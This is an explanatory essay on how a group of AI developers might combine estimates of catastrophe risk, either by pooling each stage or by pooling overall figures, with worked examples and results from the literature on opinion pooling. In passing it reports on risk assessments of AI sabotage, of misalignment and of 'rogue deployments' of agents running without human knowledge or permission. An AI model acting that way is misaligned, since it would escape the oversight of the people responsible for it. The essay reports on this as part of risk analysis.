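# Pooling stage probabilities or pooling overall estimates of AI catastrophe

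## Two ways to turn several risk estimates into one number

Opinion pooling combines several people's probability judgments into one. AI developers would need it to decide jointly whether to take an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of a very capable model or handing AI research over to AI systems. Suppose five companies agree to hold off whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, but some estimate it above 5% and others below. They would have to combine their five estimates into one before they could apply the rule.

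The obvious way to combine several risk estimates is to average them. People who worry about AI catastrophe often describe it as a sequence of events: a developer builds a system with dangerous capabilities, the system turns out to be misaligned (it pursues aims that its developers did not intend), and the safeguards around it fail. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each stage, and the group can then average those estimates stage by stage and multiply the averages. This is a different calculation from averaging the overall estimates, though it looks like a more careful version of it, and it can put the group on the other side of the 5% line.

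### Probability, conditional probability and the chain rule

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Insurers estimate probabilities by counting past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike from a physical model and the record of smaller impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that neither method works for human extinction by AI, because no past event resembles it closely enough and no theory gives its probability. That leaves subjective probability, a number for how strongly one forecaster expects the event. Subjective probabilities still have to obey the rules of arithmetic, because a forecaster whose numbers break those rules holds beliefs that cannot all be right.

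The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the supposition that A happens. Its definition, for any A with a probability above zero, is

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The same move with a third event gives the chain rule for three stages:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

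Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that dangerous capability arrives, a 50% chance that the capable system is misaligned if it does, and a 30% chance that safeguards fail if both happen. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, dangerous capability arrives in 800, the system is misaligned in 400 of those 800, and safeguards fail in 120 of those 400. The forecaster's overall estimate of catastrophe, which requires all three stages, is therefore 12%. The 80%, 50% and 30% are the stage estimates, each of which assumes that all the earlier stages have happened.

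The chain rule does not require the stages to be independent. If more capable systems are harder to align, the estimate for misalignment given capability should reflect that. Forecasters make a mistake when they multiply in the answer to a different question, such as how often AI systems in general are misaligned. A coherent forecaster reaches the same product whichever stage comes first, but the conditional questions change with the order, so a group has to fix the order before it collects any numbers.

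### Bottom-line pooling and stage pooling

Take two imaginary developers, North and South, with these estimates:

| | North | South | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Misalignment, given capability | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Failed safeguards, given both | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Whole catastrophe | 12% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

Bottom-line pooling uses only the last row.

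1. Each developer states its probability for the whole catastrophe: 12% and 0.4%.
2. The group averages the two figures and gets 6.2%.

Stage pooling uses the three rows above it.

1. Each developer states its probability for each stage, given the earlier ones.
2. The group averages each stage separately and gets 60%, 30% and 20%.
3. The group multiplies the averages: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

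The 5% rule blocks the step at 6.2% and allows it at 3.6%. Each developer's estimates are the same in both calculations, and neither developer made an arithmetic error.

The methods also differ in that stage pooling can give a new result when someone's stage probabilities change but their total does not. Suppose South had instead reached 0.4% with 5% for dangerous capability, 40% for misalignment and 20% for failed safeguards. Bottom-line pooling would still give 6.2%, since South's total is the same, but stage pooling would now give about 4.8%.

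The closest thing to stage pooling in the theoretical literature is the premise-based approach in Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (2017). The group first pools its members' probabilities for certain basic events, the premises, and then uses the results to constrain its probabilities for everything else. In one example, the basic events are rain and heat. The group pools a probability for each, but it also needs an estimate of how the two are correlated to get the probability of both occurring. Stage pooling doesn't need this extra estimate because the developers supply conditional probabilities from the second stage onward.

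Both calculations for North and South use the arithmetic mean, the sum of the estimates divided by their number. Averaging probabilities this way, with equal or unequal weights, is called linear pooling, which Dietrich and List trace back to at least 1961. The median is the middle estimate when the estimates are listed in order. If a third developer had an overall estimate of 1%, the median would be 1% and the arithmetic mean about 4.5%. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n estimates. For North's 12% and South's 0.4%, it is about 2.2%, much closer to the low figure than the arithmetic mean is.

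The choice among these averages matters a good deal for AI risk because the estimates are so far apart. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The AI experts in it gave a median probability of 3% for human extinction by AI before 2100. After months of trying to persuade one another, a quarter of them were at 0.25% or lower and another quarter at 12% or higher. The same essay points out that if most forecasters share a bias, averaging their estimates preserves it. This is also true of averaging stage probabilities. If every developer underestimates the chance that safeguards fail, the average for that stage will be too low, and so will any product that includes it.

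### Thinking in stages and pooling by stage

Whether one forecaster should reason in stages is a separate question from whether a group should average its members' stage probabilities or their overall estimates. People easily confuse the two questions because both involve the same table of stages.

For a single coherent forecaster, both methods give the same number, by the chain rule. North's three stage estimates multiply to 12%, which is also North's overall estimate. It is an open question whether splitting the problem into stages makes that 12% a better estimate than the one North would have given directly. The question is about human judgment, so experiments can help answer it. A relevant complaint is that a long list of required stages tempts people into multiplying their way to a probability that is far too low.

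North and South are both coherent, yet the two pooling methods give 6.2% and 3.6% for the group. Better reasoning by the group's members would not close this gap. One can consistently hold that every developer should work through the stages with care and that the group should then average only the totals. Evidence that people judge better when they work in stages is therefore a reason to ask for stage estimates, but it does not by itself show that the group should average them.

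Bottom-line pooling can also include a developer that gives only a total, provided that everyone means the same event by "catastrophe". Stage pooling needs a common list of stages that fits what each developer fears. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad paths in experts' thinking, in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A developer worried mainly about weapons may give a high total but a low estimate for misalignment, and the three stages above would miss most of the risk it has in mind.

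### What developers publish about their risk

Anthropic has published its overall assessments of catastrophic risk in some detail, expressing them in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The system cards released with each new model cover some dimensions of risk, particularly the model's capabilities. The company's risk reports also cover safeguards and give an overall rating.

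The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has four such ratings. It rates the risks from sabotage by AI models and from the production of known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research and development as "very low", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its own systems add to that from other developers and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Developers pooling their estimates would have to agree on which of these two risks they meant. One of the few figures near the ratings is a ratio. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that, for example, raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more, but converting that increase into a probability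 requires a baseline.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

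The argument behind the August rating is close to a calculation by stages. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic distinguished three kinds of misalignment: the kind it knows about, an unknown kind that shows up across a broad range of inputs, and an unknown kind confined to contexts narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, it multiplied the probability that the misalignment occurs by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The second factor is an amount of harm, so the product is an expected harm rather than a probability. Otherwise, the calculation clearly resembles one whose stages are misalignment and then the failure of safeguards.

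The factors have verbal ratings too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates unknown severe misalignment of the pervasive kind "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers have to turn these phrases into numbers before they can multiply them. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 5%, their products will differ by a factor of five even if they agree about everything else.

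The August rating also shows that a developer's overall estimate can differ from the one its stage estimates imply. Anthropic would have rated the risk "very low" based on its separate claims, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of the whole argument. Mowshowitz endorses this decision. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its arguments probably still support "very low". Bottom-line pooling would include this kind of adjustment, but stage pooling would omit it unless the developer also raised its stage estimates to match.

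METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a useful outside source on developers other than Anthropic. METR, an evaluation group that later reviewed Anthropic's August argument, examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during those two months. The report concerns "rogue deployments", sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). These categories closely match capability, misalignment and failed safeguards. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. This is METR's judgment, not the companies' own. METR also tried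 not to invite comparisons between the companies, whereas a study of pooling needs to know how forecasters differ.

People at the companies do give numbers when they speak for themselves. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and that Elon Musk has given about 20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science and an internal reviewer of its 2025 pilot report, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). His figure does not contradict the company's "low" rating from August, because that rating covers misalignment in Anthropic's present models and he was talking about all of AI over ten years.

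Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave two risk estimates in November. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him as saying there is "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year misalignment will leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage. He also called an AI takeover "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The second estimate is conditional on how developers build AI, not on an earlier stage of the catastrophe.

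Several of these figures are near 20%, but they don't show agreement because they measure different things. They refer to extinction, an unspecified catastrophe or the end of normal life, over a year, a decade or an unstated period. The period attached to a figure can also change when people repeat it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's 10% as applying "within the next decade", but a few paragraphs later gives the deadline as 2030. Shendruk mainly objects that such numbers make a guess sound scientific and authoritative. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, similarly told CNN that anyone who gives probabilities like that is making a wild guess.

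Anthropic's published reasoning divides the risk into stages but gives no probabilities, while executives and researchers have given figures without breaking them into stages. Comparing the two ways of pooling requires several forecasters to give probabilities for the same stages. Individuals have provided such data, including the reviewers who put their own probabilities on the six premises into which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk from power-seeking AI.

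## Why the two methods give different numbers

For North and South, bottom-line pooling gave 6.2% and stage pooling gave 3.6%. The results differ by 2.6 percentage points because North's probability in the table is higher than South's at every stage. Stage pooling doesn't capture this pattern, because the average for each stage is the same regardless of who gave which number.

The difference is easier to see if the group draws lots instead of averaging. For bottom-line pooling, it draws one developer and multiplies that developer's three estimates. For stage pooling, it draws again at each stage, so it may multiply North's estimate for capability by South's for misalignment and North's for safeguards. Over many rounds, the product averages 6.2% with a single draw and 3.6% with repeated draws. Six of the eight possible combinations in stage pooling mix the two developers' estimates, and neither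 developer believes any of those six.

### Two stages

The difference has an exact formula. Take only capability and misalignment, and write a for a developer's estimate of the first stage and b for its estimate of the second, given the first. The covariance across forecasters measures whether those who give a high a also give a high b. To calculate it, take each developer's distance from the average a, multiply it by the same developer's distance from the average b, and average the results. For one developer, the multiplication is

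(a − mean(a)) × (b − mean(b)) = ab − mean(a) × b − mean(b) × a + mean(a) × mean(b).

Now average each term over all the developers. The first becomes mean(ab). The second and third each become −mean(a) × mean(b), and the last is the same for everyone. One of the negative terms cancels the last term, which leaves

covariance = mean(ab) − mean(a) × mean(b).

Bottom-line pooling averages the products, mean(ab), while stage pooling multiplies the averages, mean(a) × mean(b). The first minus the second is the covariance of a and b across forecasters, however many there are. It is positive if the same people tend to be pessimistic at both stages and negative if pessimism at one stage tends to go with optimism at the other.

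North's first two estimates multiply to 40% and South's to 4%, for an average of 22%. Averaging the estimates at each stage first gives 60% and 30%, which multiply to 18%. North is 20 points above the average at both stages and South is 20 points below, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which equals the 4-point difference.

With two forecasters the formula is simpler still. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), derive it in the course of a proof. If one forecaster has weight w and the other 1 − w, the gap is

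w × (1 − w) × (difference at the first stage) × (difference at the second stage).

The two methods give different numbers only if the forecasters disagree about both stages. The gap is largest when the two have equal weight, because w × (1 − w) is then 1/4. If the group gave North 90% of the weight, that factor would fall to 0.09 and the gap would shrink from 4 points to about 1.4. In a two-stage problem, the gap can't exceed 25 points in either direction.

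The two methods can give different numbers even when every forecaster thinks the stages are independent, meaning that one stage does not make the next more or less likely. In an example from *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013), one forecaster gives two independent events 50% each and another gives them 80% and 60%. The average probability that both happen is 36.5%, but the averages for the separate events, 65% and 55%, multiply to 35.75%. The pooled numbers therefore imply a slight dependence between the events that neither forecaster believes in. Pennock and Wellman trace this effect to a 1903 paper by Yule.

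### Three stages

For a third stage, treat the first two as a single event with probability ab, and write c for the estimate of the third. The two-stage formula then applies to ab and c:

mean(abc) = mean(ab) × mean(c) + covariance of ab and c.

Replacing mean(ab) with mean(a) × mean(b) plus the covariance of a and b gives the whole gap:

mean(abc) − mean(a) × mean(b) × mean(c) = mean(c) × covariance of a and b + covariance of ab and c.

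Each further stage multiplies the existing gap by the average estimate for that stage, then adds one more covariance in the same way.

Here are three imaginary developers who are consistently pessimistic, moderate or optimistic.

| | Pessimist | Moderate | Optimist | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability | 90% | 50% | 20% | 53.3% |
| Misalignment, given capability | 80% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
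| Failed safeguards, given both | 50% | 20% | 10% | 26.7% |
| Whole catastrophe | 36% | 3% | 0.2% | 13.1% |

Bottom-line pooling gives 13.1%. Stage pooling multiplies the average probabilities for the three stages, 53.3%, 40% and 26.7%, and gives 5.7%. In the formula, two covariance terms account for the 7.4-point difference. The covariance between the first two stages is 0.083, which contributes 2.2 points when multiplied by the third stage's average. The covariance between the product of the first two stages and the third stage contributes the other 5.2 points.

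The Pessimist accounts for 12 of the 13.1 points, because a third of 36% is 12%. The 36% comes from multiplying the Pessimist's three high numbers together. If the group draws lots at each stage to decide whose number to use, there are 27 possible combinations. The three that take every number from the same developer average 13.1%. The other 24 average 4.8%, since nearly all of them include a low number from someone other than the Pessimist.

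Stage pooling cannot give the higher figure when the forecasters rank in the same order at every stage, as these three do. Their estimates for the first two stages have a covariance of zero or more. Multiplying each forecaster's two estimates preserves that order, so the products and the next stage's estimates also have a covariance of zero or more.

Checking the stages two at a time is not enough, however. Suppose four forecasters give (90%, 90%, 90%), (90%, 10%, 10%), (10%, 90%, 10%) and (10%, 10%, 90%). For any two stages, half of those who gave 90% for the first also gave 90% for the second, as did half of those who gave 10% for the first, so every pairwise covariance is zero. Bottom-line pooling still gives 18.9% and stage pooling 12.5%, because one forecaster is high on all three stages and nobody is low on all three.

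### Disagreements that offset each other

Suppose two developers each estimate the chance that dangerous capability will arrive and the chance that a system with that capability would be misaligned. The first developer puts these at 90% and 10%, and the second at 10% and 90%. Both therefore put the chance of a dangerous, misaligned system at 9%.

Bottom-line pooling gives 9%. Both stage averages are 50%, so stage pooling gives 25%. The covariance is 1/4 × 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.16, which matches the 16-point gap. Drawing lots for each stage's number gives four possible combinations. Two are the developers' own, at 9% each. Of the other two, one uses both low numbers and comes to 1%, and one uses both high numbers and comes to 81%. The extra risk comes from the 81%, which only an imaginary forecaster who is pessimistic about both stages would hold, and which raises the average far above what either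 developer believes.

The two developers agree on 9% for incompatible reasons, which Dietrich and List call "spurious" agreement. It is at least odd for a group to report 25% when no member goes above 9%, even if the group should ignore such agreement. Elkin and Pettigrew list several properties one might want from a pooling method, including that the result lie between the lowest and highest individual probabilities. They also give a good reason for breaking this rule. If two equally qualified doctors are 97% and 96% sure of a dosage, each may reasonably become more confident on hearing from the other, since each has some evidence that the other lacks. Stage pooling went outside the range here for a different reason. It combined one developer's fear about capability with the other's fear about alignment.

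Stage pooling has also given the higher number with real survey data. *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions* (Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen, 2018) uses estimates from 99 survey respondents in a probability model of how people find their way around airports, which has 49 linked factors. "Prior" pooling averages the respondents' answers for each factor and then runs the model once. "Posterior" pooling runs the model separately for each respondent and averages the 99 results. The probability that passengers find their way effectively was 80.6% with prior pooling and 75.2% with posterior pooling.

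The direction of that gap is no guide to forecasts of catastrophe, because airport wayfinding is not a chain of events that must all happen. The study's practical lessons are more useful. Averaging first leaves the analyst with a single model, which is quicker to update and question. Running everyone's model separately takes more work but preserves the spread of the results, which Farr and colleagues used to compare groups of travellers. Similarly, a committee that pools by stage gets one row of numbers and no record of how far apart its members' totals were.

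### More stages

If one forecaster gives 90% at every stage and another gives 10%, the average at each stage is 50%, no matter how many stages there are. As stages are added, the average of the two overall estimates quickly becomes many times larger than the product of the stage averages.

| Number of stages | Bottom-line pooling | Stage pooling | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
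| 2 | 41% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 36.5% | 12.5% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 32.8% | 6.3% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 26.6% | 1.6% | 17 |
| 10 | 17.4% | 0.1% | 179 |

The gap between the two figures peaks at almost 27 percentage points with four stages, then shrinks slowly as both figures approach zero. The ratio between them keeps growing. After the first few stages, each new stage multiplies the ratio by about 1.8, because it multiplies the pessimist's total by 0.9 and the stage-pooled figure by 0.5. With two equally weighted forecasters, bottom-line pooling can never give less than half of the higher total, but stage pooling can. Carlsmith divides the risk into six premises, though real reviewers are unlikely to differ as consistently across the stages as these two do.

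Risk analysts have the same problem when they put average values into a formula instead of averaging the formula's results. Deng (2018) observes that this shortcut gives roughly the right mean as long as the analyst ignores "state-of-knowledge correlation", the tendency of uncertain inputs to be too high or too low together because they rest on the same knowledge. Deng explains this using Jensen's inequality. If a function curves upwards, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average input. Raising a probability to the sixth power is such a function, and a forecaster does this when multiplying six equal stage estimates.

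Lower rows of the table add new obstacles to the catastrophe, so both totals fall. A group might instead divide the same catastrophe into finer stages without changing anyone's total. Suppose North and South keep their totals of 12% and 0.4%, and each gives every stage the same probability. Stage pooling then gives 6.2% with one stage, 4.2% with two, 3.5% with three and 2.8% with six. Bottom-line pooling gives 6.2% regardless of the number of stages.

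These falling figures are power means. A power mean is found by raising each number to some power t, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/t. With k equal stages, stage pooling gives the power mean of the totals with t = 1/k. *Combining Statistical Evidence When Evidence Is Measured by Relative Belief* uses power means to combine probability distributions and notes that a power mean never rises when t falls. As t approaches zero, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, which for North and South is 2.2%. So under these assumptions, whoever lists the stages can move the group's number from 6.2% to nearly 2.2% without changing anyone's overall opinion.

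### The weights that close the gap

The gap disappears if the group weights each stage estimate by the probability that its author gave to all the earlier stages happening. The calculation for the Pessimist, the Moderate and the Optimist is as follows.

1. Nothing comes before dangerous capability, so the three estimates have equal weight and average 53.3%.
2. For misalignment, the weights are the estimates for capability: 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The weighted average is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.6, or 55.6%. The plain average was 40%.
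3. For failed safeguards, the weights are the products of the first two estimates: 0.72, 0.15 and 0.02. The weighted average is (0.72 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.1) / 0.89, or 44.0%. The plain average was 26.7%.

Multiplying 53.3%, 55.6% and 44.0% gives 13.1%, the bottom-line figure. This always works, because each sum on the bottom of one fraction cancels the sum on the top of the fraction before it:

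(sum of a / n) × (sum of ab / sum of a) × (sum of abc / sum of ab) = sum of abc / n.

By the third stage the Pessimist has 81% of the weight and the Optimist about 2%. Elkin and Pettigrew give a reason for this shift, along with a theorem they credit to Raiffa (1968). In their example, Daniel and Fang are at a horse race and are equally expert. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she very probably lost. They then read in the newspaper that she won. Because Daniel's forecast was better, his opinion about today's race should now count for more. According to the theorem, if the group averages their opinions both before and after the news, and updates its own probability in the usual way, each person's new weight must be proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to Sugar's win. If Daniel and Fang started with equal weights and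 had given Sugar's win probabilities of 90% and 10%, their weights would become nine to one.

The estimates for the later stages assume that dangerous capability has arrived. In that case, the Pessimist, who gave its arrival a 90% chance, forecast better than the Optimist, who gave it 20%. Plain stage pooling doesn't account for this. One can object that a good forecast about capability is weak evidence that someone understands safeguards, and a group may have its own reasons to trust different members at different stages. If it acts on those reasons, it is choosing to depart from the average of its members' totals.

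Another way to understand the weights is to treat the forecasters' probabilities as frequencies they have observed. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2013), in *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*, describe doctors who have learned from separate groups of patients. The ideal pooled opinion would be that of a doctor who had seen all the patients. Averaging the doctors' whole probability distributions, weighted by their numbers of patients, gives this opinion when each doctor's probabilities are the frequencies observed. In one of their examples, two observers have six cases each. The first has seen event A twice, once together with event B. The second has seen A three times, twice together with B. Among all 12 cases, A and B occurred together three times, or 25%. Averaging the stages separately gives 41.7% for A and 58.3% for B given A, which multiply to 24.3%. This is too low because it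 weights the observers equally on B given A, although one has seen two relevant cases and the other three.

A and B are independent in each observer's own data but not in the combined data. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska therefore argue that a group need not preserve every independence its members agree on, since all of them may have inferred it from too few cases. The comparison with AI developers is loose, because developers have not counted catastrophes in separate samples and much of what they know comes from the same public research.

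The result of plain stage pooling also depends on the order of the stages, a defect that these weights remove. Pennock and Wellman, who call the method "family aggregation", give an example with two events and two forecasters. If the first event is the first stage, the stage averages are 50% and 60%, which multiply to 30%. If the second event is the first stage, the same beliefs produce averages of 63% and 52.9%, which multiply to 33.3%. The average of the two forecasters' totals is 36% in either order.

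Using a different average would not solve this in general. Pennock and Wellman prove that no rule can do all four of these things: pool every conditional probability separately, depend only on the members' beliefs and not on the order of events, keep any opinion that all members share, and avoid making one member a dictator. The proof does not apply to the weighted calculation because its weights at each stage come from the estimates for earlier stages, so it does not pool the stages separately.

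### Medians and geometric means

The geometric mean of raw probabilities gives the same answer whether the group multiplies first or pools first. Multiplication can be done in any order, so for two developers

√(a₁b₁ × a₂b₂) = √(a₁a₂) × √(b₁b₂).

The geometric means of the Pessimist's, the Moderate's and the Optimist's probabilities for the three stages are 44.8%, 28.8% and 21.5%. Their product is 2.8%, which is also the geometric mean of the three people's totals, 36%, 3% and 0.2%. The developers who agreed on 9% for opposite reasons also get 9% whether the geometric mean is applied to their stages or their totals.

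This also limits how low ordinary stage pooling can go. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, so the product of the stage averages is never lower than the geometric mean of the totals. Stage pooling can therefore give a result above the highest total, as it did with 25%, but never one below the lowest.

Raw geometric means make the two calculations agree, but a single 0% at any stage makes the group's answer 0%. The means for an event happening and not happening can also fail to add up to 100%. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three epidemiologists put the chance that polio is eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The geometric means are 43.8% for eradication and 45.8% for no eradication, which add up to less than 90%. The usual remedy is to rescale both figures to total 100%, which makes eradication 48.9%. For a question with two possible answers,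 this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.

With rescaling, the two methods no longer agree. Using geometric means of odds, pooling the overall estimates of the Pessimist, the Moderate and the Optimist gives 3.2%, while pooling their stage probabilities and multiplying gives 4.8%. This reverses the order found with arithmetic means of the same estimates, where stage pooling gave much the lower figure.

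With medians, the two methods may or may not give the same number. In the same case, the median total is 3%, and the stage medians of 50%, 30% and 20% also multiply to 3%, because the Moderate is in the middle at every stage. But suppose a third developer, who gives 50% at both stages, joins the two who agreed on 9%. The totals are now 9%, 9% and 25%, so their median is 9%, but the median at each stage is 50%, and multiplying those gives 25%.

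Rescaled geometric pooling does have a well-known advantage involving order, but it concerns new evidence. The result is the same whether the members update on the evidence before or after they pool. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, identify all the pooling rules with this property and the conditions under which such a rule is a geometric average. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* gives an example with two experts' opinions about a survival model, in which geometric pooling produces the same distribution in either order while linear pooling produces two different ones. The shift in weights from the horse race cancels out in geometric pooling because the probability each member gave to the evidence multiplies every outcome by the same factor, which rescaling removes.

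That advantage does not carry over to multiplying stages, because the result of rescaling depends on how finely the group divides the possible outcomes. For the two developers who agreed on 9%, rescaled geometric pooling gives 9% if the only outcomes are a misaligned, dangerous system and everything else. The result rises to 18.8% if the group also separates futures without the capability from those in which a capable system turns out to be aligned, and to 25% if the group pools each stage by itself and multiplies the results.

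## Whether a group should pool its premises or its conclusions

### The doctrinal paradox

Judges on a panel face a similar choice, though they vote yes or no instead of giving probabilities. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
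| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if the court votes on each issue and then applies the law to the results, but wins if the court votes only on the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. Mongin (2018) reports in *Judgment Aggregation* that legal scholars have found no clear-cut solution, and that the philosopher Philip Pettit has extended the problem to any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion, including expert committees.

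If yes counts as 100% and no as 0%, the paradox resembles the case of the two developers who both implied 9%. The averages for contract and breach are both 67%, which multiply to 44%, while the average for liability is 33%. Multiplying the averages gives the higher figure because Judges Y and Z disagree in ways that offset each other, as the developers did. With majority votes, deciding issue by issue can't make liability less likely than voting on it directly, because any majority that finds the defendant liable must also accept both issues. With probabilities, multiplying the averages can give the lower figure. If two judges accept both issues and the third rejects both, the court finds liability by either kind of vote, but the averages multiply to 44%, below the 67% average for liability.

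Probabilities also remove much of the paradox. A court that decides every question by majority vote can find that there was a contract and a breach but no liability, which contradicts the law. Average probabilities of 67% for a contract, 67% for a breach and 33% for both are consistent. Dietrich and List show in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (2017) that the same kinds of axioms that make one member a dictator in yes-or-no voting lead to linear pooling when members give probabilities.

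A group can therefore average its members' probabilities for the premises and the conclusion without contradicting itself. North and South would together report 60% for dangerous capability, 22% for capability with misalignment and 6.2% for catastrophe. They could not also report the plain average of their estimates for misalignment given capability, which is 30%, because the first two figures imply about 37% (22% divided by 60%).

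### Pooling the premises

The main axiom of the premise-based approach, independence on premises, is that the group's probability for a premise may depend only on the members' probabilities for that premise. Dietrich and List limit this to "basic" events. They argue that it would be odd to set the probability that "the economy will grow or atmospheric CO2 causes global warming" without considering what the members think about growth and about CO2.

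They give three reasons for accepting the axiom for basic events. First, if people form their views on a premise and then derive other views from it, those other views add nothing to the group's judgment of the premise. Second, a group may want to act as a single reasoner that settles its premises and then accepts what follows from them. Third, one can define a premise as any event for which the axiom is desirable, though this makes the axiom true by definition and doesn't help identify the premises.

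Their main example has three premises:

- Atmospheric CO2 is above a certain threshold.
- There is a mechanism by which CO2 above that threshold makes Arctic summers ice-free.
- Arctic summers are ice-free.

The third must be true if the other two are, but it can also be true for some other reason. Dietrich and List add the requirement that if every member is certain of one premise given another, the group must be too. They prove that only weighted averages, with the same weights for every premise, satisfy both requirements if the premises are suitably connected. This means that some set of at least three premises or their negations cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection from the set can be. Here the set is high CO2, a working mechanism and summers that still have ice.

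The weights must match because otherwise the group's probabilities can be inconsistent. Suppose two experts are both certain that CO2 is above the threshold. The first is also certain of the mechanism and of ice-free summers, and the second is certain that both are false. If the group gives the first expert 90% of the weight on the mechanism but 50% on the ice, it will be certain of high CO2, 90% sure of the mechanism and only 50% sure of ice-free summers. But ice-free summers must be at least as likely as high CO2 and the mechanism together, so the group should be at least 90% sure of them. If the first expert instead gets more weight on the ice than on the mechanism, swapping the experts' opinions produces the same kind of inconsistency.

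Looser connections among the premises are enough to force linear pooling if the group must preserve its members' shared certainty about every event, including complicated combinations. If the group need only preserve certainty about single premises, the connections must be tighter than those in the Arctic example to force linear pooling.

These theorems give only limited support to stage pooling. Their premises are events, whereas the developers' later stage estimates are conditional probabilities. Any set of conditional probabilities for successive stages is coherent, so the group could trust North more on misalignment and South more on safeguards without contradicting itself. The group could instead use three events as its premises: dangerous capability, capability with misalignment, and all three stages together. Each of these events includes the next, and Dietrich and List show that such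 "nested" premises permit rules other than linear pooling. If the group still averages the probabilities of these premises, the result for the last one is the average of the developers' overall estimates.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The best argument for looking at premises is that people can agree on a conclusion for reasons that contradict each other. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) uses this point against the Pareto principle, that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. He objects that the principle treats agreement for shared reasons and agreement for conflicting reasons alike.

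An example from Elkin and Pettigrew shows how this can happen. Jasper and Kamal are thinking of seeing a film called *Ocean*, which is either a nature documentary or a casino heist. Jasper would enjoy the documentary (a value of 3) and hate the heist (−5), and he thinks there is a 75% chance it's the documentary. Kamal has the opposite tastes and the opposite probabilities. Each expects the trip to be worth 1 on average, and staying at home is worth 0, so both want to go. But if they average their probabilities, each type of film has a 50% chance, and the trip is worth −1 on average to each of them. At least one of them is too optimistic about getting the film he wants.

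Dietrich and List use the same idea to justify preserving agreement on premises but not necessarily on other events. It is a good reason to think a group doesn't have to keep 9% just because two developers agree on it. But it doesn't justify adopting the 25% that stage pooling gives, since the developers' disagreement about the stages could equally mean that both are too worried.

Pettit's case for pooling premises, as Kornhauser and Sager describe it, is that a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has accepted the propositions that lead to that decision and has given members a proper chance to contest them. A developer told not to release a model could use test results to challenge the group's estimate of a 20% chance that safeguards fail. The developer would have less to challenge if the group had only averaged its members' overall estimates of catastrophe.

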